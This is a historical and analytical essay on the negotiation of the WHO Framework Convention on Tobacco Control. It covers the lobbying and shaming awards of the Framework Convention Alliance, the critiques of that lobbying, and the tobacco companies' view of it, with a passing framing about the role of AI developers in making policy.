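# Civil society in the tobacco treaty negotiations, Article 5.3, and the case for excluding AI developers from policymaking

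## The tobacco treaty and how it was negotiated

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is an international treaty that commits governments to reduce smoking through taxes, advertising bans, health warnings, smoke-free laws and other measures. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, negotiated it between October 2000 and February 2003 and adopted it on 21 May 2003. It was WHO's first treaty, and it came into force on 27 February 2005. A coalition of health charities and campaign groups, the Framework Convention Alliance, played an unusually large part in the negotiations. The treaty contains an unusual clause, Article 5.3, which obliges governments to protect their tobacco policy from the interests of the tobacco industry. That clause raises the question of whether companies in other industries, including those that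 train general-purpose AI models, should have any part in writing the rules meant to regulate them.

### The framework convention as a legal form

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general terms and leaves the details to later agreements. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, write that it has at least two parts. The convention records the facts that governments agree on, sets broad standards, and creates institutions, such as regular meetings of the member states, to continue the work. Protocols then add specific commitments. Each protocol is a separate treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, so a government can accept the general aim years before it is ready to accept specific numbers or deadlines.

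The model for the tobacco treaty was the set of agreements protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained only general obligations and did not limit any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set a timetable for cutting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that were destroying the ozone, and an amendment agreed in London in 1990 tightened it. World consumption of CFCs fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 tonnes in 1996, and Taylor and Bettcher credit the treaties with part of that fall. The example probably makes a general convention followed by stricter protocols look more effective than it is, because only a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Emissions kept rising after the climate convention of 1992, which has the same structure.

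In *20 Years of FCTC*, the physician Alfred Munzer mentions two alternatives to a framework convention: a treaty between tobacco-producing and tobacco-consuming countries, and the addition of tobacco to the international convention on narcotics. He thinks the framework convention was the most flexible tool available, but that its main danger was that the text would stay too general to require prompt action. Negotiators argued over this danger for the next three years.

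WHO had held the power to make treaties since its founding in 1948. Article 19 of its constitution lets the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all member states, adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, and the convention then binds each state that accepts it. The Assembly did not use this power for half a century. It passed binding regulations on infectious disease under a separate article but otherwise mostly issued recommendations. To explain this, Taylor and Bettcher point to the traditional view of public health as a national concern, with infectious disease as the main exception. Habit within WHO probably mattered too, because doctors ran the organisation and saw its job as giving technical advice.

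The case for a tobacco treaty was that smoking was no longer only a national problem. *The framework convention on tobacco control* (Collin, Lee and Bissell, 2002) argues that an increasingly global industry called for regulation across borders, while health systems remained national. The large cigarette companies had moved into Latin America in the 1960s, the industrialising economies of Asia in the 1980s, and Africa, China and eastern Europe in the 1990s. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, lowered barriers to trade in tobacco and covered unmanufactured leaf for the first time. Taylor and Bettcher put the number of smokers in 2000 at about 1.25 billion, some 800 million of them in developing countries, and deaths from tobacco at four million a year.

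A government acting alone can do little about smuggled cigarettes or advertising broadcast from abroad. But it can raise taxes and print warnings on its own, and most of the treaty's requirements are domestic measures like these. The need for cross-border cooperation therefore explains only part of the treaty's appeal. A treaty also gives a health ministry something to cite in disputes with the finance and agriculture ministries. Brazil's health minister, José Serra, backed the negotiations partly because he saw that they directly affected Brazil's tobacco programme, according to an official interviewed for *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Lee, Chagas and Novotny, 2010).

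### From a proposal to a mandate, 1993–1999

WHO worked on tobacco before the idea of a treaty arose, but it only gave advice, which governments could ignore. *Balancing science and political economy* dates this work from 1970, when WHO adopted its first resolution on tobacco. Expert reports followed in 1975 and 1979, and WHO set up a small permanent programme called "Tobacco or Health" in 1980.

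Allyn Taylor, an international lawyer, had been arguing that WHO should use its treaty power to advance health in general. In 1993 she and Ruth Roemer, a specialist in public health law, decided to apply the idea to tobacco, as Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere (2005), in *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, recount. In 1995 the two women put several options to WHO and recommended a framework convention with protocols. Some officials resisted. WHO's lawyers preferred a non-binding code of conduct, the kind of instrument the Assembly had adopted in 1981 for the marketing of baby formula. A code is quicker to agree and no parliament has to ratify it, but a state that disregards it breaks no law. (This is the proposers' own account of the origin, and it naturally puts them near the centre.)

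In May 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a study of whether an international instrument was feasible, and in May 1996 it voted to start developing a framework convention. Very little happened for the next two years because the resolution had no funding and no senior official was pushing for the work.

That changed in July 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a physician and former prime minister of Norway, became WHO's director-general. She made tobacco and malaria her two leading priorities and set up a unit, the Tobacco Free Initiative, to run the treaty project. She also ordered an inquiry, which reported in 2000, into the tobacco companies' infiltration of WHO.

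In May 1999 the Assembly, which then had 191 member states, agreed by consensus to open negotiations. Taylor and Bettcher report that a record 50 countries took the floor to pledge political and financial support, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and several large tobacco growers and exporters. The United States and China were among the 50, but both spent much of the next three years trying to weaken the text.

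### Six sessions in Geneva

The 1999 resolution set out two stages. A technical working group, open to every member state, met in October 1999 and March 2000 and prepared draft elements of a treaty. An Intergovernmental Negotiating Body (INB), also open to every member state, then had until May 2003 to turn them into a text. It met six times in Geneva.

| Session | Dates | Main business |
|---|---|---|
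| INB-1 | 16–21 October 2000 | Choice of chair; first exchange of positions |
| INB-2 | 30 April–5 May 2001 | First debate on a draft by the chair |
| INB-3 | 22–28 November 2001 | Rival wordings, article by article |
| INB-4 | 18–23 March 2002 | More of the same, under a new chair |
| INB-5 | 14–25 October 2002 | Debate on the new chair's shorter draft |
| INB-6 | 17–28 February 2003 | Final bargaining, with agreement on 1 March |

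The INB worked by consensus. The chair circulated a draft, delegations proposed changes, and any wording that somebody opposed went into square brackets until no state objected. Working groups took the articles in batches, and when a group got stuck, its chair called an informal meeting of the governments that cared most. Tania Cavalcante, a Brazilian official whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, describes these meetings as a deliberate strategy for dealing with an impasse. When the brackets multiplied, the INB chair's main power was to issue a new compromise draft and make delegations negotiate from it.

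WHO's constitution allowed the Assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. Few governments wanted a vote, because it could not make the losing side ratify, and a tobacco treaty without the biggest producers and the home countries of the biggest companies looked weak. Consensus therefore gave reluctant states considerable leverage, though not quite a veto each. It requires only that no government formally objects at the end, and a government that finds itself alone has to decide whether to be seen wrecking a health treaty.

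The delegations were very unequal. The United States and Japan could send teams with lawyers and trade specialists, while many poorer countries sent one or two health officials and no lawyer. Travel to Geneva was expensive, and the health ministries that WHO ordinarily deals with had no treaty lawyers to send because they had never had to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats already posted in Geneva could have helped, but trade took up much of their time. Vera Luiza da Costa e Silva, the Brazilian doctor who came to head the Tobacco Free Initiative, called the World Trade Organization the "great star" of the city in those years. A lone delegate could not sit in two working groups at once, and might have nobody to ask how a phrase like "in accordance with national law" would affect an obligation. The Alliance set out to provide the help these delegations lacked.

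### The blocs

The states that wanted a strong treaty were mostly poor or small. Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), in *WHO FCTC*, list India, Thailand, Canada, New Zealand, the Pacific and Caribbean islands and the whole of Africa. Laurent Huber was the Alliance's first director, so he was describing his own allies, and "the whole of Africa" is an overstatement. The African states did bargain as a bloc and generally for stronger wording, but Zimbabwe and Malawi, which both depend partly on tobacco exports, joined the treaty only in 2014 and 2023 respectively. The South-East Asian states also coordinated their positions. Bargaining as a region partly offset the weakness of small delegations, since one speaker could represent forty governments.

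The United States, Germany, Japan and China were usually on the other side. Japan's government was the majority owner of Japan Tobacco, one of the three largest international cigarette companies. China ran a state tobacco monopoly and had about 300 million smokers, nearly a quarter of the world's total. Germany objected above all to a ban on advertising. In October 2000 it had just persuaded the European Court of Justice to strike down a European Union directive that imposed one. Because the EU's members tried to negotiate from a common position, German resistance held back governments that were otherwise sympathetic. The American position hardened after George W. Bush took office in January 2001. Thomas Novotny, who led the US delegation in the early sessions and is a co-author of the study of Brazil by Lee and colleagues, left the post that year.

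The tobacco companies tried to exploit these differences from outside the negotiations. An internal British American Tobacco document, quoted by Lee and colleagues, describes a lobbying campaign aimed at "finance, trade, agriculture and employment ministers around the world" rather than health ministers. The industry also argued that rich English-speaking countries were imposing their concern with tobacco control on poor countries that had more urgent problems.

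That argument was hard to sustain with Brazil in the chair. Brazil was one of the largest growers and exporters of tobacco, but it also had some of the strictest tobacco rules. It was the second country, after Canada, to put graphic warnings on packets, and the first to ban terms such as "light" and "mild". In 1999 the government set up a commission of nine ministries, including agriculture and trade, to agree on a single national position before its diplomats spoke. Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador in Geneva and an experienced trade and disarmament negotiator, chaired the INB until he moved to London, and Luiz Felipe de Seixas Corrêa succeeded him in 2002. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, who assisted both men, said of Brazil that "we represented both conflicting interests". Lee and colleagues rely heavily on interviews with Brazilian officials, and their account is flattering, but the US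 delegation also praised Amorim's "good leadership".

The six deputy chairs came from the United States, Australia, Iran, India, South Africa and Turkey. They were chosen to balance rich and poor countries and to encourage activity in each region. When INB-6 closed, the United States and Germany were the notable exceptions to the agreement, according to the Canadian Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Neither blocked the text in May 2003, when the Assembly adopted it by consensus.

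### What the treaty requires and who has joined

*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* sorts the treaty's duties into governance, which includes Article 5.3, demand and supply. On the demand side, the Parties (the states and the European Union, which are legally bound by the treaty) must protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public places and transport, help smokers to quit, and consider using taxes to cut consumption. Within three years of joining, they must ban misleading packaging and require health warnings that cover at least 30% of the main faces of the packet, and preferably half. Within five years, they must ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict it as far as their constitutions allow. On the supply side, they must act against smuggling, prohibit sales to minors, and promote other livelihoods for tobacco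 growers and workers "as appropriate". They need only consider taking action on legal liability. Article 2.1 encourages them to go beyond these requirements.

The percentages and deadlines make the FCTC much more specific than the Vienna Convention, and it has also developed differently from the ozone model. The Parties have agreed only one protocol, on illicit trade, which took effect in 2018 and had 72 Parties in March 2026. Most of the added detail is in eight sets of guidelines, adopted by consensus at the Conference of the Parties (COP), the treaty's governing body, which normally meets every two years. Guidelines need no ratification, and how far they bind the Parties is debatable. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026) takes the strong view that a Party acting in good faith must take them into account when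 working out its treaty obligations.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect and had them by the end of November 2004. In March 2026 it had 183 Parties (182 countries and the European Union). A government's position in the negotiations only loosely predicts whether it joined. Japan and Germany ratified in 2004 and China in 2005. The United States signed in May 2004, but no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. Indonesia, one of the world's largest cigarette markets, never signed. Argentina has signed but not ratified, as has Switzerland, where governments negotiated the treaty.

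## How the Framework Convention Alliance organised and lobbied

Before work on the treaty began, only a handful of international and regional non-governmental organisations (NGOs) dealt solely with tobacco, and most of them worked alone. The Framework Convention Alliance, formed in 1999, gave them a common organisation. Laurent Huber, its first director, recalls in the same anniversary series as Munzer that it remained a loose coalition until it incorporated in Switzerland in 2003. Its successor, the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control (GATC), which took its present name in 2022, gives the same dates.

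### Members, money and decisions

Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a charity in Washington, served as the secretariat for seventeen years. It hired Huber in September 2000, a month before the first negotiating session, and told him to do everything he could for the treaty. The steering committee included Judith Wilkenfeld of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, another Washington group, but also Mary Assunta from Malaysia and Shane Bradbrook, who ran a Maori anti-smoking coalition in New Zealand.

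In early 2004 the American campaigner Anna White counted more than 200 Alliance member organisations in 93 countries in *Controlling Big Tobacco*, published in Multinational Monitor. *Advocacy for Impact*, a 2005 report for the Aspen Institute, gives more than 200 in 100 countries. Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025) give more than 500 in over 100 countries. They mention this figure alongside the campaign for a strong treaty, but it must date from later, since the counts from just after the negotiations are around 200. The number of countries hardly changed after 2004, so most of the later growth probably came from groups joining in countries where the Alliance already had members.

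The money came from rich countries. Huber calls the resources modest but gives no total. ASH helped campaigners from low-income countries attend the sessions, and at times also helped government representatives from those countries who knew about tobacco control. It was odd for a lobby group to help the delegates it had come to persuade.

Members disagreed on some issues at first. Huber remembers that many campaigners thought smoke-free bars and restaurants went too far. Members argued over positions through a closed web link between sessions and met in person every day during them. Wilkenfeld told White that the Alliance worked "on a basis of total consensus and complete respect". Once members settled a position, they were expected to present it to delegates as the view of the whole Alliance.

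A consensus rule gives a small group from a poor country more influence than its budget would, because the others need its agreement. It is harder to tell how far this offset the influence of Western money and a secretariat in Washington. *Advocacy for Impact*, which Huber and Arendt-Manning quote, credits the Alliance with a "decisively democratic and egalitarian feel" and describes fierce debates even over funding. But most of the testimony comes from people who helped to run the coalition. A common opponent must also have made agreement easier.

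### Infact and the second network

A second coalition, the Network for Accountability of Tobacco Transnationals (NATT), worked alongside the Alliance. Its leading member was Infact, an American group that campaigned against corporate abuses and had organised a boycott of Nestlé over baby formula. According to White, NATT had more than 75 member groups in 50 countries in early 2004, and many of them also belonged to the Alliance. Global Health Watch describes both networks as products of the negotiations, which drew consumer and environmental groups into a field that health charities had dominated.

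NATT put more of its effort into attacking the companies directly. It organised International Weeks of Resistance before several negotiating rounds. Members held press conferences, got Infact's documentary *Making a Killing* shown on television, and demonstrated at sites of British American Tobacco and Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest American cigarette company. NATT also had its own mock prize, the Marlboro Man Award, for governments and companies that tried to sabotage the treaty.

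Alliance members collected examples of tobacco companies trying to influence national delegations. The Zambia Consumer Association found that the industry had telephoned Zambian delegates in Geneva to press for certain positions. Infact published the case in a 2003 report, *Treaty Trespassers*, partly to discourage other governments from talking to the companies.

The two networks overlapped in methods as much as in membership. NATT's people also lobbied delegates, and the Alliance staged its own protests. Akinbode Oluwafemi, a Nigerian campaigner on NATT's steering committee, credits special briefings for African delegates with strengthening the region's support for the treaty "after some initial resistance", in White's words. This suggests that African countries did not all want a strong treaty from the outset. According to Muyunda Ililonga of the Zambian association, the delegates came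 to see that tobacco was not benefiting their economies and that the companies were looking to Africa for future customers.

White took part in this campaign. She worked for Essential Action, which organised protests with Infact and belonged to the same parent organisation as *Multinational Monitor*. Her article is a good source on what the campaigners did, but a less reliable one on how much difference it made.

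### A day at a negotiating session

Each morning the Alliance gave delegates a newsletter, the *Alliance Bulletin*. It explained the issues due for debate, recommended policies, reported what governments had argued, and exposed industry tactics. The back page carried two awards for governments' conduct the day before, the Orchid for praise and the Dirty Ashtray for shame. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association in Canada helped edit the newsletter.

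The *Alliance Bulletin* of 19 February 2003, the third day of the last session, shows the *Bulletin*'s tone. In an editorial in French, Huber and Véronique Le Clézio protested that negotiators had considerably weakened the chair's text and accused a minority of rich countries of holding the talks hostage. The next page reported that about a hundred activists had rallied in Germany against Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government. Delegates could learn from the issue which parts of the draft the Alliance cared about and which governments it blamed.

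Alliance members also held a daily strategy meeting to coordinate their messages, events and press releases. They ran lunchtime seminars where tobacco control experts spoke to any delegates who wanted to come. For officials who had to cover several subjects alone, an hour with a specialist was probably the quickest way to prepare.

During breaks, the lobbyists talked to delegates in the corridors. They also arranged side meetings, with mixed results. At the second session, in 2001, Huber asked a group of European delegates whether they would support an article on protection from secondhand smoke. An Irish official told him firmly that it was not feasible and spoke of a "right of smokers to smoke". A few years later, Ireland became the first country to introduce a comprehensive smoking ban in indoor workplaces, including pubs.

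Lobbying in the corridors mattered partly because the Alliance could not attend every meeting. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Campaign Joins International…* records that, at the first session, the Alliance asked for full NGO participation in all meetings, including those of the working groups. It also asked governments to give tobacco companies no official part in the negotiations and no seat on any advisory, scientific or enforcement body. Two years later, the February editorial complained that governments excluded NGOs more systematically than before, while industry representatives sat in the delegations of countries that opposed an effective treaty. Health campaigners also sat in some government delegations, so the line between lobbyist and negotiator was not always clear on their side either.

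Besides making arguments, the Alliance drafted the treaty language it wanted and published comments on the chair's text, which delegates used extensively. This helped because delegates negotiated the text bracket by bracket. A health official with no lawyer might know that an obligation was too weak but not how to rewrite it. With a sentence from the Alliance, the official could propose a competent amendment to the working group that afternoon.

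At their daily meeting, the campaigners decided what to release to the press and when. They also staged displays for photographers. One was a "death clock", which counted the people killed by tobacco since the negotiations began. At the then-current estimate of four million deaths a year, it would have advanced by about 11,000 a day. Activists also dressed as "Mr Butts", a giant cigarette, to hand delegates signatures from a petition.

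At the final session, NGOs lined up outside the room where governments were discussing the last draft and held signs telling the US delegation to go home. Hatai Chitanondh, a Thai delegate who worked closely with the campaigners, told White that the signs had an immediate effect. He said an American had previously given a strong rebuttal every time he proposed wording that put health above trade, but now the Americans stayed quiet and let a few friendly governments reply. This is one ally's impression, and by his account the opposition to his wording continued.

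### Work in capitals and the drive for ratification

Delegates in Geneva acted on instructions from home, so the Alliance also had to work in their home countries. Between sessions, each member organisation lobbied its own government, using tactics that suited the country. The Alliance supplemented this with regional advice and meetings with officials. In the United States, campaigners e-mailed, faxed and telephoned Kenneth Bernard, the head of the delegation. Before the last round, Infact and Essential Action put up a ten-foot Marlboro packet labelled "U.S. Pack of Lies" outside the health department in Washington.

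The campaign continued after the Assembly adopted the treaty in May 2003. By the end of that year, more than 80 countries had signed it, but only five of the required 40 had ratified it. As the June 2004 deadline for signing approached, Alliance members went door to door among countries' permanent missions to the United Nations in New York. To speed up ratification, the Alliance then held workshops in all six WHO regions and gave small grants to national projects.

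Huber credits the visits in New York with numerous signatures. He is more careful about ratification, claiming only that the work "may have contributed" to how quickly the treaty came into force. That seems about right. Many governments would have signed before the deadline anyway, since signing takes little effort. Ratification usually requires approval from a cabinet or a parliament, and a local group that keeps asking about it could plausibly save months.

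### Evidence of influence

The main academic study of the Alliance is Mamudu and Glantz's *Civil Society and the Negotiation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2009), which draws on archives and interviews. Its numbered source list, published separately, has 50 items. Ten are interviews from 2005 and 2006 with unnamed participants. More than half are internal tobacco company files that litigation in the United States had made public, and the rest include WHO documents and the *Bulletin*.

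The company files show that the industry watched the campaigners closely. Matt Winokur of Philip Morris wrote a memo about the death clock on 22 October 1999, a year before formal negotiations began. Another file from 1999 is titled "List of Major Advocates for Tobacco Control".

Mamudu and Glantz conclude that the Alliance influenced governments' positions through its newsletter, symbolic shaming and work with the media. They attribute this to the internet, which let the Alliance mobilise groups and resources across many countries, and to its framing of tobacco as a global public health issue, which put governments that talked about trade on the defensive.

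Their evidence is strong on what the Alliance did and what participants and companies thought of it, but weaker on what would have happened otherwise. The African states, for instance, might have pressed for strong wording without a newsletter, and interviews held years later cannot show whether they would have. Glantz was also a prominent advocate of tobacco control. For both reasons, it helps to have accounts from people who wanted the Alliance to fail, or at least disliked how it worked.

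### The complaint of an American negotiator

Gregory Jacob, a Justice Department lawyer, served on the US delegation from 2001 to 2003. His 2004 article about the experience, *Without Reservation*, describes the same seminars, corridor lobbying and morning newsletter as the campaigners do. He wrote that the NGOs "exerted tremendous influence" and compared them to "deeply entrenched Washington insiders". He also called much of their information valuable and accurate. Huber and Arendt-Manning quote his account with some pride.

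They leave out Jacob's main complaint, which he repeats in *Administering the Mark of Cain* (2018). The NGOs were offering the only free legal help in Geneva to the small delegations that had come without a lawyer. Jacob argues that the NGOs' influence came from this help and not from the merit of their views. He accuses them of giving slanted advice, so that "more than one delegation was hoodwinked" by "all-too-frequently distorted versions of the truth". The 2004 article gives specific examples.

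Jacob had a stake in this too. He represented a government that the *Bulletin* regularly attacked, and the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prompted and supported his return to the subject. But he thought the final text of the treaty was beneficial. He criticised the process, which he thought other negotiations should not copy.

Many of these delegates would have had no legal help without the Alliance, and Jacob's own account of delegations without lawyers supports this reply. They also had no obviously neutral adviser to turn to. Jacob considers WHO's secretariat as partisan as the NGOs, and an American or Japanese lawyer explaining the draft to a delegate from a small island would also have been representing a client. The Alliance at least printed its aims every morning, so delegates could see that it was not neutral.

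This shows that the delegations were probably better off with the Alliance than with no help, but not that the advice was sound. A delegate may know that an adviser wants a strong treaty and still be unable to tell whether the adviser's reading of a clause is correct. If Jacob's examples are accurate, the NGOs abused a dependence they had not created. WHO or the richer governments could have reduced that dependence by paying for independent lawyers.

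Governments could still catch mistakes later, because a state's justice and foreign ministries could read the text themselves before the state ratified it. A delegation misled in Geneva could therefore help put a stronger clause into the treaty, but it could not commit its country to that clause.

Jacob also makes an argument that is hard to reconcile with the idea that delegates were deceived. He writes that most of them were health officials, and that many had failed to get strict tobacco laws past their own governments. They hoped to write those laws into the treaty and then use international pressure at home, and some admitted this from the floor. This fits the Brazilian health minister's reasons for backing the negotiations. Officials like these already wanted most of what the Alliance wanted, so if anyone was being outmanoeuvred, it was their colleagues in the finance and trade ministries.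 The Alliance would then have had less persuading to do than either its supporters or Jacob suggest, and its main contribution would have been to equip people who already agreed with it.

### What the companies thought

Philip Morris and British American Tobacco began studying the NGOs before the Alliance existed. For *Through tobacco industry eyes*, Gonzalez, Green and Glantz (2011) screened more than 2,000 internal documents and used 506 to reconstruct what each company believed.

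Philip Morris hired Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, a consulting firm that specialised in monitoring activists. In December 1997 the firm delivered two papers on how treaties come about. It argued that NGOs gain power by attaching themselves to "epistemic communities", groups of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Policymakers who don't understand the science tend to trust such experts. Activists campaign on an issue until an international body takes it up, and may sponsor the conferences at which governments first discuss it informally. The officials in charge sometimes ask experts to write a first draft, and if the activists have won over the experts, that draft already contains the activists' ideas.

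The consultants thought stopping the treaty was unrealistic. They advised Philip Morris to copy its opponents by getting friendly NGOs admitted to the talks, finding allies among groups concerned with free trade or development, and working through sympathetic governments. The company looked into getting a place for the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which the industry had organised in 1984 to lobby against tobacco control, but the negotiating body refused the association observer status.

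British American Tobacco's analysts thought that NGOs get involved when people believe neither companies nor governments are dealing with a problem, and that international regulation follows if companies and governments keep failing. A company handbook from 2001 noted that the public trusted NGOs more than either. The analysts therefore wanted to improve the company's image. The company sought partnerships with environmental and development charities, one of which, Worldaware, withdrew in 2000 because of the company's reputation. From 1999 the company also led Project Cerberus, an industry effort to offer a voluntary global code in place of the treaty.

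Both companies failed to prevent the treaty, and both then turned to working through third parties and friendly governments. These papers were not meant for the public, so they are good evidence that the companies took the NGOs seriously. They are weaker evidence of the NGOs' actual power, because consultants who sell advice about activists have a reason to exaggerate it. The two papers for Philip Morris also predate the Alliance by more than a year, so they can offer only predictions of what it would do. Gonzalez and colleagues found fewer relevant documents from after 2000 and none from after 2003, so the decisive sessions are thinly covered.

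Nearly everyone who testified to the Alliance's influence had some reason to exaggerate it. Its leaders wanted recognition, and Jacob wanted to discredit the process. The two academic studies provide less independent confirmation than they appear to, because Glantz co-wrote both and both rely on the same company archives. Still, all these sources agree that the Alliance mattered, and Jacob watched it at work for two years.

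### How much of an outsider was it?

The Alliance depended on governments' decision to negotiate a treaty. In their short commentary *State Support*, Marten and Smith (2017) object to accounts of global health that give networks of campaigners most of the credit. They write that governments made the decision to negotiate, and also funded and directed WHO to help create an alliance that would coordinate the NGOs. On this view, the Alliance was partly a state project from the beginning. Marten and Smith do not say how much money was given or which governments gave it. The timing fits their argument, since the Alliance was formed in the year the Assembly approved the negotiations.

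Marten and Smith describe a "legitimacy loop" in which governments gave the campaigners recognition and access, and the campaigners made the governments' position look like a public demand. NGOs could also use tactics that states could not. For example, a Canadian diplomat could not reasonably stand in a corridor with a sign telling the Americans to go home, but might be glad that campaigners were doing so.

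WHO had reason to welcome civil society groups, since it was new to treaty-making and faced hostile companies and several reluctant governments. Collin, Lee and Bissell note that it deliberately sought a broad range of interests in the negotiations, these groups in particular. Brundtland, its director-general, later called the Alliance's part in organising them "crucial" to the treaty's success. In 1997, consultants for Philip Morris had similarly described an earlier coalition of NGOs, founded in 1994, as WHO's main tool for mobilising support. Governments eventually included the point in Article 4.7 of the treaty, which calls the participation of civil society "essential".

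The Alliance acted independently of WHO. Its members set their own positions, attacked governments that funded WHO, and complained when chairs shut them out of meetings. They had no vote and no right to attend every meeting, but WHO encouraged them and most delegations sympathised with them. Like the Alliance, the tobacco companies had no vote and needed governments to speak for them. Their allies included some of the most powerful states in the negotiations, but far fewer of the health officials who made up most of the delegates.

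## The awards that shamed obstructive governments

The two awards on the back page of the *Alliance Bulletin* were the Alliance's bluntest way of pressuring a government. The Orchid praised a delegation for its conduct and the Dirty Ashtray rebuked one, usually in a single sentence, and delegates could read them before the morning's debate. Neither award had any formal consequence, but Mamudu and Glantz credit the shaming with some of the Alliance's influence. The Alliance's successor still gives both awards at meetings of the treaty's Parties.

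### How the Alliance chose the winners

The Alliance chose the winners itself. Its printed citations gave a reason but mentioned no jury or vote. The University of Otago, whose tobacco researchers backed a rebuke to New Zealand in 2025, describes the choice as following "a review of international progress and consideration of each country's performance". That sounds like a careful assessment of a country's record. The daily prizes were for the previous day's conduct, so they must have been decided more quickly, probably at the Alliance's strategy meeting, where members discussed what they had seen and heard.

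The campaigners could give awards only for conduct they knew about. On 19 February 2003 the *Alliance Bulletin* gave the Dirty Ashtray to the United States and China for opposing NGO access to informal sessions. It awarded no Orchid, explaining "information unavailable, see above". In an article on the same page, the NGOs asked to observe the larger informal meetings, which most delegations attended and which, they argued, the rules already opened to them. They did not ask to speak, or to enter the small contact groups where governments struck bargains. Closing the larger meetings made it harder for the Alliance to report what a delegation had argued, so a government that disliked the awards had another reason to keep the NGOs out.

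Outsiders can now follow the treaty's meetings more easily. The Alliance posts its bulletin online after each day's session. Vital Strategies (2021), a health organisation that belongs to the Alliance, reports that accredited journalists attended the open sessions of a COP for the first time at COP9, in November 2021.

### Why a delegate might mind

Delegates in Geneva usually spoke on instructions that few people at home had seen. A dated rebuke that gave a reason provided journalists and opposition politicians with something to ask about, and the Alliance had member groups in many capitals to pass it on. Delegates who hoped to win support for an amendment also would not want all their colleagues to start the day by reading a joke about them.

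Regional blocs could add to the pressure. Criticism of Germany embarrassed other EU governments that disagreed with Germany's position, and gave them grounds to complain to the German government. A small country that depended on its region's joint speaker had even more to lose from a quarrel with its neighbours.

The awards can shame a government only if someone whose opinion matters to it disapproves of what it did. A delegate carrying out a policy that ministers and voters support can take a Dirty Ashtray home as proof that they stood firm. A health official overruled by the finance ministry may even welcome one.

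### Recipients and reasons

Mamudu and Glantz compiled a list of the winners from all six negotiating sessions. Canada received a Dirty Ashtray despite being one of the treaty's strongest supporters, and China received both awards at INB-6. The Alliance evidently judged governments on their conduct as well as their reputation, and could rebuke a government and then praise it within a fortnight. Its willingness to criticise supportive governments also made the awards harder to dismiss as a list of its enemies.

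In a 2021 opinion piece for the Pakistani outlet Technology Times, Daud Malik quotes several of the older award citations. He supports tobacco harm reduction, which encourages smokers to switch to less dangerous nicotine products such as vapes, and he thinks the Alliance punished any view that differed from its own. The table combines his examples with later ones.

| Meeting | Recipient of the Dirty Ashtray | Reason given |
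|---|---|---|
| INB-2, May 2001 | United States | Trying to weaken the provisions on tax and price, "light" and "low" branding, and packaging |
| INB-6, 19 February 2003 | United States and China | Opposing NGO access to informal sessions |
| INB-6, 21 February 2003 | United Nations and WHO | Making delegates breathe smoky air while they debated a tobacco treaty |
| 2008 | China | Preferring beautiful cigarette packets to its citizens' health |
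| 2008 | Japan | A pattern of behaviour aimed at undermining a strong protocol |
| COP9, November 2021 | Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, El Salvador and the Philippines, among others | Delaying business or repeating pro-industry messages |
| COP10, February 2024 | Philippines | "Obstinate dispute and delay" throughout the meeting |
| COP11, November 2025 | New Zealand | Presenting its policy as a success after reversing reforms |
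| COP11, November 2025 | Saint Kitts and Nevis | A proposal on new nicotine products |
| COP11, 19 November 2025 | Every Party that objected to a draft decision on Article 2.1 | Wrongly insisting that the draft would create new obligations |

Some of these citations contain useful information. From the May 2001 citation, a delegate could learn which American proposals to watch for, and an American official could learn what to change. The complaint about China's taste in cigarette packets was mostly ridicule. The rebuke to the UN and WHO was a joke about the organisation that had encouraged the Alliance, though it was fair to criticise smoking in a building where governments were negotiating a tobacco treaty.

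The last award in the table concerned 16 "forward-looking measures", possible steps beyond the treaty's minimum requirements. According to Tobacco Reporter's *'Forward-Looking Measures' Spark Tension at COP11*, the citation pointed out that the draft merely invited Parties to consider them. The award used this legal argument to insult its recipients, but it named no country, which must have made it much easier for each of them to ignore.

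The Orchids rewarded many kinds of conduct. At COP9 they went to Parties that kept to the agenda, helped pass the budget or supported including civil society. Iran won recognition for proposing a declaration on the treaty and recovery from COVID-19. In its bulletin at the end of COP10, the Global Alliance for Tobacco Control gave an Orchid to Panama, the host, partly for its hospitality.

### Germany and the United States

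Germany is the government most likely to have changed its position because of shaming. It had resisted an advertising ban throughout the negotiations, and Malik lists it among the recipients of the Dirty Ashtray. Shortly before INB-6, Germany announced that it would accept the chair's current text, which would let the EU adopt a common position.

The *Bulletin* reported that week that activists at a protest in Berlin had handed in more than 2,000 signatures. The protest cannot explain the announcement, because its speakers had already heard about it. They also complained that the text had become a skeleton of earlier versions, largely because of Germany. If they were right, the draft had already shifted towards Germany's position before Germany moved towards it. Germany also had little to fear from the advertising clause, since the draft made any ban subject to national constitutions.

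Pressure from the rest of Europe explains the timing at least as well as the awards do. Agence Europe's *EU isolated at preparatory meeting for WHO anti-smoking convention* (2002) reported the bloc's isolation at INB-4 eleven months before the German announcement. The protesters themselves said Germany had kept the EU from taking an adequate position, much to the concern of every other member state. Those states could raise the matter with the German government in meetings that campaigners did not attend.

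Germany still opposed advertising bans. In December 2002 it voted against a new, narrower EU directive on tobacco advertising. In 2003 it asked the European Court of Justice to annul the directive, and it lost the case in 2006. At the close of INB-6, the Non-Smokers' Rights Association still listed Germany as an exception to the agreement. The Alliance's criticism may have helped other European governments argue with the German government, but the record shows that Germany made a limited concession under pressure from several directions.

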